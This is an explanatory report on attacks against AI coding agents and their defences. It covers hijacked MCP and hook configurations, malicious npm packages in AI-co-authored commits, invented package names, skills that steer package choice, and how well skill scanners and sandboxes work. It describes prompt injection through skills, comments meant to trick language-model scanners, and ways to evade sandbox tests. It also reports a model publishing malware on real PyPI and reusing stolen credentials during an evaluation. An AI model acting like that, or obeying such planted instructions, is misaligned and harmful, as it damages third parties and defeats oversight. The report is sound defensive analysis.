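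In August 2025, Check Point described a flaw in Cursor that it named MCPoison. Cursor asked users to approve each MCP server entry in a project but remembered the approval by the entry's name. An attacker who could edit a shared repository could add a harmless entry such as the date server, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace its command. Cursor would run the new command without asking. The attack resembles the one through AIR's skill, except that Cursor could have detected the change, because the altered command was in the file that the user had approved.

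### What vendors changed

Cursor fixed MCPoison in July 2025, before Check Point published its findings, and now asks for approval again after any change to an entry. In May 2025, GitHub began warning about invisible characters in files, which makes instructions hidden with them easier to spot. The warning would not have helped against Miasma's instruction for Cursor, which was in plain English.

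Gemini CLI warns the user again when a hook's command changes, but Claude Code did not when SafeDep compared the two. SafeDep also links the attack on Claude Code to two flaws, CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852. Anthropic has fixed both, but they involved project settings that took effect before the user accepted the trust prompt. A hook that runs only after the user accepts is using the feature as designed.

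Companies can also use a Claude Code setting, mentioned by Fogel, that lets administrators block every hook they have not vetted. This would have stopped Miasma's Claude Code hook, but it applies only to hooks, so it would not have blocked the MCP server entry that SANDWORM_MODE added. The test command in package.json needs separate protection, since npm runs it without first prompting the user to trust the folder.

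Approval questions are also a weak defence once malware is running on the computer. They work best against threats in someone else's repository. SANDWORM_MODE edited the user's settings with the user's own permissions. Malware with that access could also change the record of what the user had approved, if the agent program keeps it in an ordinary file.

### Detecting a changed configuration

For files in a repository, the simplest defence is to review agent configuration as carefully as program code. SafeDep and Fogel recommend this, and it would have given a reviewer a good chance of catching Miasma, because a commit labelled as a dependency update does not need to add hooks for Claude Code and Gemini. But the worm pushed some of its commits straight to the main branch, where nobody had to approve them. To catch those, a developer would have needed to inspect the files after cloning the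 repository and before opening it in an agent.

Settings in a user's home folder are harder to monitor because usually nobody reviews them. CrowdStrike tried to write detection rules for 14 of SANDWORM_MODE's behaviours. Nine produced some usable signal, and only two were reliable enough to show to customers as alerts. Much of the malware's activity looked like normal work, because coding agents also write configuration files and start other programs, and release systems publish packages all day. According to CrowdStrike, security companies do not yet know what normal changes to MCP servers and agents' settings look like. The delay before the second stage also made detection harder, since a company might have deleted its records of the original import by the time an agent's settings changed.

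Semantic scanners could read instructions that older tools cannot interpret, but attackers have tried to manipulate these scanners too. Fogel cites findings by StepSecurity and Socket that the later strain of Miasma included comments aimed at language models that scan code. One version tried to get the model to call the file clean, and another tried to make it refuse to examine the file. Fogel recommends using such a model alongside malware signatures and dynamic analysis, which do not follow instructions in code comments.

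## PromptMink, 2026: a malicious package in a commit co-authored by an AI model

On 28 February 2026, a commit to openpaw-graveyard, an autonomous cryptocurrency-trading agent, added an npm dependency that brought in credential-stealing malware. The commit listed Anthropic's Claude Opus model as a co-author. ReversingLabs found the commit while tracking a campaign it named PromptMink (Pezo, 2026, *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*). Unlike SANDWORM_MODE, this malware did not have to change any agent's settings. It came in ordinary packages but, unusually, an AI model may have chosen one of them.

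### A useful package and a disposable one

The commit added @solana-launchpad/sdk, which offered functions for working with the cryptocurrency network Solana. Its own code was harmless, but installing it also installed its many dependencies. Most of these were popular packages such as axios, but one, @validate-sdk/v2, belonged to the attackers. Its functions, described as tools for checking and encoding data, also collected files containing keys and passwords and sent them to the attackers' server.

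Pezo calls the two layers bait and payload. The event-stream attacker also hid the payload in a dependency, but had to take over a popular library first. The PromptMink attackers built both layers themselves and could swap the payload whenever someone detected it. On 7 October 2025 npm removed an earlier payload package, @hash-validator/v2. The attackers released @validate-sdk/v2 the same day, with the same code and version number, and then updated the bait to depend on it. They made a similar swap in another bait package on 20 November, the day the security company JFrog published a report on part of the campaign. The bait packages kept their names and histories throughout.

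The first payloads were a few kilobytes. In February 2026 the attackers packed the malicious code with a complete copy of Node.js, which increased the package to about 85 megabytes. That was unusually large for a small validation tool, and in March they switched to a more compact compiled component. Later versions could also copy the source code of whole projects and add the attackers' own login key to the victim's computer so they could return.

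ReversingLabs counted 60 packages and more than 300 versions over seven months. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* gives the number of packages as "more than 60". The published list includes bait packages that contain no malware, and many names differ only slightly, such as pino-pretty-logger and pretty-pino-logger. The list is better evidence of the attackers' persistence than of their success. Pezo describes only two cases of anyone using the packages and gives no figure for stolen money.

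### Attribution to Famous Chollima

Pezo attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a North Korean state-sponsored group. ReversingLabs had previously linked the group to fake job interviews in which developers received malicious packages as part of a coding test. Some of the evidence is weak by itself, since many criminals target cryptocurrency developers and use the same commercial hosting service. More specific evidence comes from overlaps with other campaigns attributed to North Korea, including how the malware's servers organised stolen data. Nobody outside ReversingLabs can easily judge how much each piece of evidence contributed to the attribution.

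Pezo uses no other name for the group. The Hacker News adds the alias Shifty Corsair and connects the group with a long-running campaign called Contagious Interview and with North Koreans who fraudulently obtain remote IT jobs. Of the three accounts, only Infosecurity Magazine gives the aliases APT37 and Reaper. Security companies often group North Korean hackers differently, so it is safer to use only the name in the original report.

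### What the co-author label shows

A co-author credit is a line of text in a commit's message. Coding agents often add it automatically, but a person can also type or delete it. The credit in openpaw-graveyard makes it likely that a developer used Claude Opus for some of the work in that commit, but it doesn't show which part.

The model may have searched for a Solana tool and chosen the bait package. The developer may instead have asked for that package by name, or added it by hand and left the model to write the code around it. A record of the session would show which happened, but Pezo does not cite one. His headline nevertheless says that Claude added the malware. OECD's *AI-Assisted Commit Enables North Korean Malware Attack on Crypto Trading Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, likewise attributes the malicious dependency to the model. The co-author label is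 not enough to support that conclusion, and it doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the commit before accepting it.

Pezo's other case is slightly better evidence that an agent chose the package. In a January 2026 post on Moltbook, a website where AI agents write about their work, a bot called Zora described creating a cryptocurrency token and wrote that @solana-launchpad/sdk had a function it needed. That is a reason to use the package, but the reason comes from the bot's own account, and the bot's owner may have suggested the package.

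Pezo infers from the large number of packages and their boastful README files that the attackers were targeting coding agents. That is plausible, but a boastful README can attract people too. He also claims that the packages deceived agents more successfully than humans, but two cases can't establish that. The evidence that the attackers used language models to write the malware is much stronger, because they left a model-generated question in one README about whether to obscure the README as well.

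### How an agent chooses a package

A developer who needs a date library might search npm, open a few pages, and compare the packages' download counts and maintainers. A coding agent asked to display dates in British style may write the import line without opening any of these pages, using a package name that often appears in similar code in its training data. Or it may search the registry and read the documentation, which the package's publisher wrote. It then adds the package to the project's dependencies or, if it has permission, runs the install command itself. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust Me, Import This* that developers often accept a model's package recommendations without checking them rigorously.

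Many people also choose packages carelessly. But Pezo points out that an attacker who wants to deceive an agent can test the bait in advance, because the victim's agent may run on a model that anyone can use. An attacker trying to deceive human developers usually has to publish the package and wait.

An agent can also be more thorough than a hurried developer, since it can look up every dependency every time. Pezo demonstrates this with an MCP server that gives agents access to ReversingLabs' data on packages. With that data, Google's Gemini advised against installing @solana-launchpad/sdk. The test was easy because ReversingLabs already knew the package was bait, and the company was also promoting its own service.

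Still, such a lookup could have protected openpaw-graveyard. ReversingLabs had been detecting malicious versions of @validate-sdk/v2 since October 2025, more than four months before the commit. The lookup would have needed to cover indirect dependencies, because the project's dependency list included only the bait package. A lock file would also have listed the payload, but a reviewer could easily have overlooked one more validation package among dozens of dependencies.

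Other common precautions would have helped less. Both packages were several months old, so waiting a day before installing new releases would not have kept them out. npm's later restriction on install scripts probably wouldn't have helped either, because the malware was in functions that a program called after installation.

Like the attack on Microsoft's agent-framework, PromptMink was a conventional supply-chain attack, because the stealer worked the same way whether a person or a model chose the package.

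### Package names that models invent

The PromptMink packages existed and had some of their advertised features. A model that relies on learned patterns can also recommend a package that doesn't exist. If an attacker registers the invented name, the next developer or agent to follow the same recommendation installs the attacker's code. Unlike typosquatting, this attack relies on a model's mistake rather than a person's. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with the term "slopsquatting" for it.

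*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) measured how often models name packages that don't exist. Churilov gave five models almost 40,000 programming questions each and checked the package names in their answers against npm and PyPI. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the package mentions were of packages that did not exist when the model answered.

Spracklen and colleagues had earlier put the same questions to models from 2023 and 2024, and found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. The commercial models have therefore improved little, but DeepSeek V3.2, the only openly available model in Churilov's test, now matched them at 4.8%. Smaller models that people run on their own computers may still do worse. All five of Churilov's models came out by March 2026, so his figures don't cover the newest ones.

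All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach users of models from four different companies. Churilov suggests that the models learned from the same tutorials, which often call a package by an informal name. More than half of the invented names differ from a real package's name by a single character. Attackers can't register all of them, because some are in another organisation's namespace and PyPI prohibits others.

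These figures come from the November 2026 version of the study. Earlier versions reported 127 shared names and rates of up to 6.1%, partly because they counted some correct code as an error. Python programmers sometimes install a package under one name and import it under another. For example, they install scikit-image but import skimage. A model that writes "import skimage" has not invented a package, although an agent that tries to install "skimage" will get something else.

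So far attackers seem to have made little use of these names. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware. He did not inspect most of the others, and researchers also register such names to keep attackers from using them. The list of shared names was accidentally public during those months, yet people registered names on it no more often than others, though the comparison was too small to rule out a modest effect. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had hosted malware before removing it.

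Churilov did not test agents that can look up packages. Such an agent would get an error when it tried to install a package that doesn't exist, and could then search for the right one. But if an attacker has already registered the name, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no error.

*Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of models that run on a developer's own computer, shows how hard the next check is. Its detector flagged 179 of 823 package results as invented, but half of the flagged names existed on PyPI and were flagged because their registry information looked suspicious. Some may have been traps, but one was a name that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, uses for one of its own packages. A tool that blocked every such name would also block legitimate software.

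### Skills that steer the choice

An attacker can try to influence which package a model chooses instead of waiting for it to make a mistake. Liu, Hsu and colleagues tested whether a skill could make a model favour a particular package when the user asks for ordinary code, an attack they call dependency steering.

The researchers started with harmless skills and automatically added text favouring a package of their choice. They then gave five freely available models Python tasks that programmers would normally solve with an established library. The researchers counted a success whenever the chosen package appeared in the model's import lines, install commands or list of dependencies.

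The altered skills led models to name the chosen package in 21% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the set of questions. Phi-4-mini, a small general-purpose model, was the least affected, at 21% to 36%. The largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, named the package in at least 62% of tasks in every set, and in 100% in one set. Skills developed against one model often worked on others too.

A plain recommendation in the skill, without the automated process, succeeded in 1.5% to 87.5% of tasks, depending on the model. Some models resisted a plain recommendation when the chosen name was a misspelling of a popular library's name, probably because they corrected it as a typo. Text from the automated process largely overcame this.

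These results apply to skills whose author makes little effort to hide the aim. In the main runs, the researchers optimised the text only for success and allowed it to name the package. When they removed the name or obscured it heavily, the success rate fell to zero. A reviewer could therefore look for unfamiliar package names in a skill, but many legitimate skills also name the packages an agent should use, so the reviewer would have to investigate the package too.

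The study tested no commercial coding agents, and its models were much smaller than those in Churilov's test. It also measured only what the models wrote, whereas a real agent might look up the package, notice that it was new and choose another, or the user might refuse the installation. But such a skill would not need to contain malware or ask for private files. The attack would begin through the agent, with the skill influencing the model, and become a conventional supply-chain attack once the package ran.

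### A package published by an agent

In one incident from 2026, the agent was the attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its model Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious Python package on the real PyPI during a test of its hacking skills. The test environment should have had no internet access, but it was misconfigured. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security systems removed it. One of the 15 was a security company's malware scanner, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further into that company's systems. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had wrongly assumed that everything they reached was simulated. It withdrew that view in a later assessment, which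 found that Mythos 5 had acted recklessly and had explained away clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Having an AI model as the publisher was new, but the package itself was ordinary, and computers did not need an AI agent to run it.

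## What scanners find and miss in agent skills

ClawHub began scanning its skills in February 2026, soon after the first reports on ClawHavoc. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Integrates VirusTotal Scanning to Detect Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) describes the procedure. ClawHub calculates a hash for each skill and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If there is no match, VirusTotal examines the skill with Code Insight, which uses a language model. ClawHub then approves benign skills, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans skills every day in case a clean one has turned malicious.

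By the end of May, ClawHub was also using two other scanners, which made it possible to compare their results on the same skills.

### Three scanners on 67,453 skills

Koc and colleagues collected the latest public version of 67,453 ClawHub skills on 31 May 2026, along with the results from all three scanners. They describe VirusTotal as running antivirus and reputation checks on the bundled files. A static scanner searches the text and code for patterns such as dangerous commands, exposed access keys and downloads from untrusted sources. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses fixed rules and a language model to assess what a skill's instructions and declared abilities would let an agent do.

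| Scanner | What it mainly inspects | Skills flagged | Share of all skills | Flagged among the 206 judged malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files and the reputation of web addresses | 5,225 | 7.7% | 150 |
| Static analysis | Patterns in code and text | 4,434 | 6.6% | 26 |
| SkillSpector | Instructions and declared abilities | 32,856 | 48.7% | 14 |

The scanners seldom agreed on which skills to flag. At least one of them flagged 35,600 skills, just over half the registry, but all three flagged only 468, or 0.69% of the registry. For 81.9% of the flagged skills, the warning came from only one scanner.

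The disagreement is less surprising than these figures make it look. SkillSpector produced 91% of the warnings that no other scanner shared because it flags nearly half of all skills. The static scanner flagged only 4,434 skills, so all three scanners could have flagged at most 4,434 of the same skills. They also agreed somewhat more often than chance would predict. SkillSpector flagged 63% of the skills that VirusTotal flagged, compared with 49% of all skills.

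A SkillSpector warning does not mean that a skill is malicious. One skill, granola, copies the user's meeting notes to local files using a desktop app's login session. It received SkillSpector's maximum risk score of 100, but ClawHub judged it clean because the skill discloses what it does. Another skill, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer, controls Roku television devices. ClawHub judged it suspicious because it could also receive commands through channels that its documentation did not properly explain.

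### The 206 malicious verdicts

ClawScan, the registry's automated reviewer, gives each skill a final verdict. It classified 41,743 skills as clean, 25,504 as suspicious and 206 as malicious. Fifty of the 206 had no flags from any of the three scanners. ClawScan classified them as malicious on other grounds, such as their origin and moderation record.

Koc and colleagues attribute the gap between VirusTotal's 150 and SkillSpector's 14 to what the tools inspect. Antivirus engines check the bundled files, where ordinary malware usually is, while SkillSpector concentrates on instructions and permissions. This explanation is plausible, but 150 out of 206 is not a detection rate. ClawScan's verdicts come from a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 99.6% of cases, which is given the scanners' results before it produces a verdict. If VirusTotal's warnings strongly influence the verdicts, VirusTotal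 will appear to detect most malicious skills even if some of those verdicts are wrong. And if every scanner missed a malicious skill, ClawScan may well have called it clean and left it out of the 206.

Koc and colleagues acknowledge that no human checked the verdicts they released, and ask other researchers not to treat them as the truth. They also point out that SkillSpector and ClawScan both rely on language models and may therefore make the same mistakes.

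The label "malicious" also covers more than malware. ClawHub gave it to a browser-automation skill that openly promotes bypassing websites' bot checks. The skill might not harm the person who installs it, so an antivirus engine would be unlikely to flag it.

All of the paper's authors work for the OpenClaw Foundation or NVIDIA, the organisations behind the registry and SkillSpector. They conclude that the scanners complement one another and that a registry needs several. The data support this, but they also show that SkillSpector did worse than chance. It caught 14 of the 206, while flagging the same number of skills at random would have caught about 100. SkillSpector may be useful for telling people what a skill could do, but a registry shouldn't count on it to find malware.

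VirusTotal's warnings also need interpretation. ClawHub judged fewer than 3% of the skills VirusTotal flagged to be malicious. It judged most of the others suspicious and about a third of them clean.

### Harm without suspicious code

*SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured detection separately for 16 kinds of attack. Its static scanner adds up the results of five checks. It counts dangerous-looking commands, checks whether text has the statistical pattern of encoded data, and traces sensitive data from where code reads it to where code sends it. It also looks for unusual combinations of packages and for code that does things the skill's description doesn't mention.

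They tested the scanner on 2,000 real skills, which they treated as harmless, and 266 malicious ones they had made, mostly by inserting an attack into a real skill. The scanner caught 26 of the 28 skills that sent data to an attacker (93%), 5 of the 12 that used prompt injection (42%) and none of the 11 that destroyed files with ordinary commands. It caught 8 of the 29 that fetched and ran a remote script (28%), which is roughly what ClawHavoc's setup instructions did.

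With groups this small, the exact percentages mean little. One more detection would have raised the detection rate for prompt injection by eight percentage points. A scanner that catches one destructive skill in five would miss all 11 about 9% of the time. The attacks were also artificial, and Chen and colleagues accept that a determined attacker might disguise a skill more thoroughly than they did.

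An example helps explain the zero. Suppose a skill helps people build websites and deletes a folder of temporary files when it finishes. An attacker could publish a skill that uses the same command to delete the folder where the user keeps all their projects. The command is standard, contacts no server and contains nothing encoded, so four of the five checks would find little. The remaining check, which counts dangerous commands, could treat every deletion as dangerous, but then it would flag many harmless skills. To distinguish the two skills, a scanner would have to work out what the folder contains and whether the user wants it deleted.

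Prompt injection can leave even less evidence, because a harmful instruction to an agent can be written entirely in prose, with no code to detect. The five skills that the scanner caught contained blocks of code as well as prose.

Such skills seem to be common among those people send to VirusTotal. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) covers 35,878 submitted skills. VirusTotal classed 6,637 of them as malicious and found that 62% of these contained no malicious code, only harmful instructions in their documentation. One skill looked up World Health Organization statistics but directed the agent to report a false figure for malaria in Nigeria, an attack that neither steals a password nor runs a program.

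These numbers are weak evidence of how many skills on a registry are malicious, since people may be more likely to submit a skill they already distrust. The labels also came from VirusTotal's own automated analysis.

### Honest skills that look dangerous

Making a scanner more sensitive helps it catch more attacks, but it also flags more legitimate skills. Chen and colleagues ran their scanner on the SKILL.md files of 138,133 real skills and manually reviewed the highest-scoring ones. Most were legitimate security tools, such as skills for testing a company's defences, which contain commands that look like attacks for good reason.

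Koc and colleagues' data show the same problem. SkillSpector warned about data leaving the computer in 2.9% of clean skills and 3.9% of suspicious ones. Legitimate skills may also need to send data, for example to deliver a summary of someone's email. Warnings about dangerous code execution separated the groups better, appearing in 0.7% of clean skills and 5.2% of suspicious ones.

*SkillGate* reports the false-positive rates of two existing scanners on a test set of 1,650 skills, of which 9.1% were malicious. ClawVet, which relies on fixed patterns, flagged 50.4% of the harmless skills and SkillScanner flagged 17.4%, both too high for developers to tolerate for long.

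SkillGate flagged only 1.13% of the harmless skills and caught 77% of the malicious ones. It searches each skill for 530 patterns and sends the passages around any matches to a language model, which classifies them as dangerous or not. Most of the remaining false alarms came from documentation that contained harmless Base64 text.

This design uses less compute because two-thirds of the skills never reach the model. But if none of the patterns match, SkillGate by default approves the skill without consulting the model, so a harmful request in ordinary prose could pass without any check of its meaning. The researchers also assumed the attacker didn't know SkillGate was in use.

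### Language models as reviewers

Other semantic scanners send more of the skill to a model. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) describes one that combines several language-model judges with fixed rules. Each of its eight policies covers a different kind of threat, such as malicious code or instructions unrelated to the skill's stated purpose.

A model can flag attacks that a static scanner misses, and vice versa. Chen and colleagues had an agent use their malicious skills in a sandbox and recorded whether the model flagged the danger. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 69% of the code-based attacks and the static scanner caught 68%, but they did better on different kinds of attack. Claude flagged 84% of the skills that ran a compiled program, compared with 42% for the scanner, but only 56% of those that hid code inside other data, compared with 93% for the scanner.

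Claude did not always refuse when it noticed an attack. It often continued with part of the task, although it leaked the planted credentials in only 1 of 150 runs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked credentials in 12 of 236 runs, but its tests included additional kinds of attack, and Chen and colleagues call the comparison preliminary. Both models are also well behind the newest ones.

A language model's rating of a skill can also depend on whether it accepts the skill's explanation of its own code. The security company Trail of Bits found an example in Anthropic's official skills for Microsoft Office files. A script in those skills loads extra code into another program to work around a restriction in certain sandboxes. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* says it is hard to imagine anything more suspicious in a skill. But the script includes an explanation, and the language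 model in Cisco's scanner accepted it and rated the risk as low. One of the scanner's fixed rules rated the same script as medium.

The author's explanation happened to be honest, but neither the model nor the rule could check it independently. A scanner will flag legitimate workarounds if it ignores such explanations, but if it accepts them, it can also accept false ones.

### When attackers prepare for the scanner

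The tests so far mostly used attacks that had not been adapted to a particular scanner. Trail of Bits wrote four openly malicious skills and got them past Cisco's scanner and those used by ClawHub and skills.sh, in most cases with less than an hour's work. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) disguised 1,613 real malicious skills without changing their harmful behaviour. The more effective of its two disguises got past each of eight scanners over 90% of the time.

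Attackers can often run the scanner themselves, so they can revise a skill until it passes and only then publish it. Trail of Bits argues that this makes even prompt injection against a scanner's language model practical, since an attacker can keep trying different wordings. Attackers also learn from a registry's rejection that the current version doesn't work.

Most malicious skills that VirusTotal has found are much less well prepared. In its October analysis, only 90 of the 6,637 malicious skills (1.4%) used one of three methods to hide the harmful instruction from human reviewers. Some used comments that web pages do not display, and a few used invisible characters. In most of the skills that used none of these methods, anyone who opened the files could have seen the harmful text, although it might have looked routine.

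One of the 90 posed as a tool for checking agents' memory files for hidden text but contained hidden text itself. It also included a visible statement, addressed to automated reviewers, that the skill was safe. Its payload was a harmless demonstration that only added a phrase to the agent's answers, and several of the other concealed attacks were also harmless demonstrations.

VirusTotal recommends reading the original file to the end, not the version a website displays. It also advises scanner developers to remove invisible characters before analysing a skill. These precautions take little effort and would work against the methods in its sample.

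The figure of 1.4% covers only skills that VirusTotal caught, so hidden instructions may be more common than it suggests.

### Watching what a skill does

To detect disguised skills, Ji and colleagues developed SkillDetonate, which gives a skill to an agent in a sandbox and monitors the files, programs and network connections involved in the session. It judges the skill by this activity, not by asking the agent's model whether the skill is malicious. The agent in their tests used a DeepSeek model.

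When a skill tells the agent to read the user's login key, SkillDetonate supplies a unique label in place of the key, so there is no real secret to steal. If a program reads the labelled data, SkillDetonate treats everything the program later writes as labelled too, so compressing or encrypting the data doesn't hide it. SkillDetonate can also track the label through the language model. The label is unique, so if the model's next command contains it, the data must have come from the key file.

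SkillDetonate raises an alarm if labelled data goes to an address that isn't on an approved list, or if the skill causes changes outside approved folders or runs a program from an untrusted source. When a skill creates new instructions during the test, SkillDetonate gives those to the agent too.

Tracking the labels mainly prevents false alarms. When Ji and colleagues switched it off, detection fell by about one percentage point, but false alarms rose from 2% to 16%. Like GuardDog, SkillDetonate looks for a link between reading sensitive data and contacting a server, but it does so while the skill is running.

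SkillDetonate caught 96.7% of a set of artificial attacks and 87.3% of real malicious skills, both averaged over the original and disguised versions. Disguising the artificial attacks made little difference. The 87.3% excludes 81 of the 703 real skills because their attacks would not run in a single Linux sandbox. If a registry counted those as misses, the rate would be about 77%. The exclusion matters for campaigns like ClawHavoc, whose malware was for Macs and Windows computers.

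### Why the sandbox misses some attacks

Most of the real skills that SkillDetonate missed did nothing harmful during the test because the agent read the malicious instruction but did not carry it out. Another agent might have obeyed the same instruction. Ji and colleagues suggest training an agent to follow every instruction, so that the sandbox can observe the result.

In other cases the attack needed an account that the sandbox did not have, or a server that had since gone offline. A few tests timed out after 15 minutes. An attacker could also write a skill that tries to detect a test and does nothing malicious during it. Conventional malware has done this for years, and a skill can also instruct the agent to judge whether it is running in a sandbox.

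Some harmful skills would not break either of SkillDetonate's rules even if the agent followed their instructions fully. The skill with the false malaria figure and money-radar, the ClawHub skill that always recommended products through links that paid its publisher, don't need to read a secret, change a protected file or install a program. A sandbox test also cannot catch content that an attacker replaces after the test, as AIR did with its documentation page.

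Dynamic analysis is slow, too. SkillDetonate took an average of 153 seconds per skill, compared with 21 for Cisco's scanner. One machine running it could just about keep up with the 500 new skills a day that people were submitting to ClawHub in early February. Scanning all 67,453 skills in Koc and colleagues' data once would take the same machine about four months. Repeating the scan every day, as ClawHub does with VirusTotal, would require about 120 machines.

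### Why most alarms would be false

As with GuardDog's false alarms on npm, a 2% false alarm rate is a serious problem because malicious skills are so rare. Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills, of which 160 are malicious. This assumed share is close to the 0.16% that Liu and colleagues confirmed in other registries. Suppose also that the registry's scanner performs as SkillDetonate did on the artificial attacks, detecting about 97% of malicious skills and wrongly flagging about 2% of harmless ones.

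The scanner would catch about 155 of the 160 malicious skills. It would also raise false alarms on 2% of the 99,840 harmless ones, or about 1,997. Only about 7% of the 2,152 alarms would be real. Checking them all, at ten minutes each, would take one person about nine weeks.

Better detection would hardly help, because the detection rate has little effect on the share of alarms that are real. If that rate fell to the 87% that SkillDetonate achieved on real malicious skills, the scanner would find 139 of the 160, and the share would fall only from 7.2% to 6.5%. The false-alarm rate matters far more, and it is the least certain number in the calculation. It comes from three false alarms among 150 harmless samples, which were three versions each of 50 skills. Even if the samples had been independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 5.7%, so between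 3% and 28% of the alarms would be real.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how many of the scanned skills are malicious. ClawScan's 206 malicious verdicts are about 305 per 100,000 skills, and at that rate about 13% of the alarms would be real. All of these figures combine results from different studies, so they illustrate the problem but do not predict what any registry would see.

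To reduce the work, Chen and colleagues propose that a registry run a fast static scan on every skill, use a language model to check the skills the scan flags, and contain whatever remains in a sandbox. They estimate that this would cost about a fiftieth as much as sending every skill to a model. The saving comes from skipping the model for most skills, but their static scanner gave no warning for the skills that destroyed files. Such skills would never reach the model, so only the sandbox could limit the damage.

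### Are existing tools blind to skills?

A common claim is that ordinary security tools cannot detect attacks in skills. SkillGate states that malicious skill files bypass static tools designed for source code. OpenClaw made a narrower claim when it introduced the VirusTotal checks, warning that a harmful instruction in natural language "won't trigger a virus signature" (quoted in iTnews' *Under malware threat, runaway AI agent project OpenClaw turns to Google's VirusTotal*).

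The narrower statement is right, but many malicious skills also contain or download ordinary malware, as the ClawHavoc skills did. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawScan judged malicious. Although VirusTotal's results influenced those verdicts, it evidently finds malware in skills.

Ji and colleagues' own results are stronger evidence that scanners can detect malicious skills. They ran Cisco's scanner, which combines patterns with an optional language model, on the 622 real malicious skills before disguising them. It caught 98.6%, compared with 87.6% for SkillDetonate. After the skills were disguised, Cisco's rate fell to about 10%. It caught only 64% of the undisguised artificial attacks, so the high result may depend on the kinds of malicious skill in the collection.

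Language-model scanners can also assess files that contain no program. Google Cloud reports that Code Insight, VirusTotal's scanner, flagged a malicious settings file for the VS Code editor because of what the file would make the editor do. An analyst at Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary, confirmed that the file was malicious. An antivirus signature would have required an earlier copy of the file or a similar one. However, Google owns VirusTotal and is reporting on its own product, and one success doesn't show how often Code Insight fails.

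As a group, the scanners catch a good deal of the malware that careless attackers put in skills, so "blind" is too strong a word for them. The October figures suggest that most known attackers are still careless. A warning is worth investigating, but a clean result is much weaker evidence, especially for a skill that consists mainly of prose or comes from someone who had a reason to prepare for the scan.

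### Curated catalogues

Trail of Bits thinks better scanners will help only slightly and that organisations should change where they get skills. It strongly discourages using ClawHub, skills.sh and similar marketplaces for agents that handle anything sensitive. It proposes instead that each organisation keep a catalogue of skills its own staff have reviewed, pin each skill to a specific version, and control who can add or update them. Anthropic already lets organisations manage the plugins available to their users in some of its products.

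The main advantage of a company catalogue is that an attacker can't reach users just by passing an automated check. On a public registry, anyone can keep submitting skills until one passes. To get into a company's catalogue, the attacker has to persuade a reviewer, who can ask who wrote the skill and whether anybody needs it. A reviewer with 50 skills to consider can also read them properly, which nobody could do with the tens of thousands on ClawHub.

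Trail of Bits maintains its own open-source catalogue, so it is recommending something it offers. But its advice does not depend on that catalogue, and companies have long used private registries for ordinary packages in much the same way.

A curated catalogue depends on its reviewers, and the people who accepted AIR's skill could not have known what its linked page would later contain. The catalogue would therefore need to exclude skills that fetch outside instructions, or keep reviewed copies of what they fetch. Reviewers would also need to check every update, or the catalogue would gradually fill with old versions.

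Registries can use part of this approach without reviewing everything by hand. ClawHub accepts only certain file types and excludes compiled programs and archives. According to Trail of Bits, this rules out some attacks with little inconvenience to honest authors. Trail of Bits also proposed a strict mode for Cisco's scanner that rejects files it cannot examine. Neither measure stops a harmful instruction written in plain English, because a SKILL.md file containing one is still valid.
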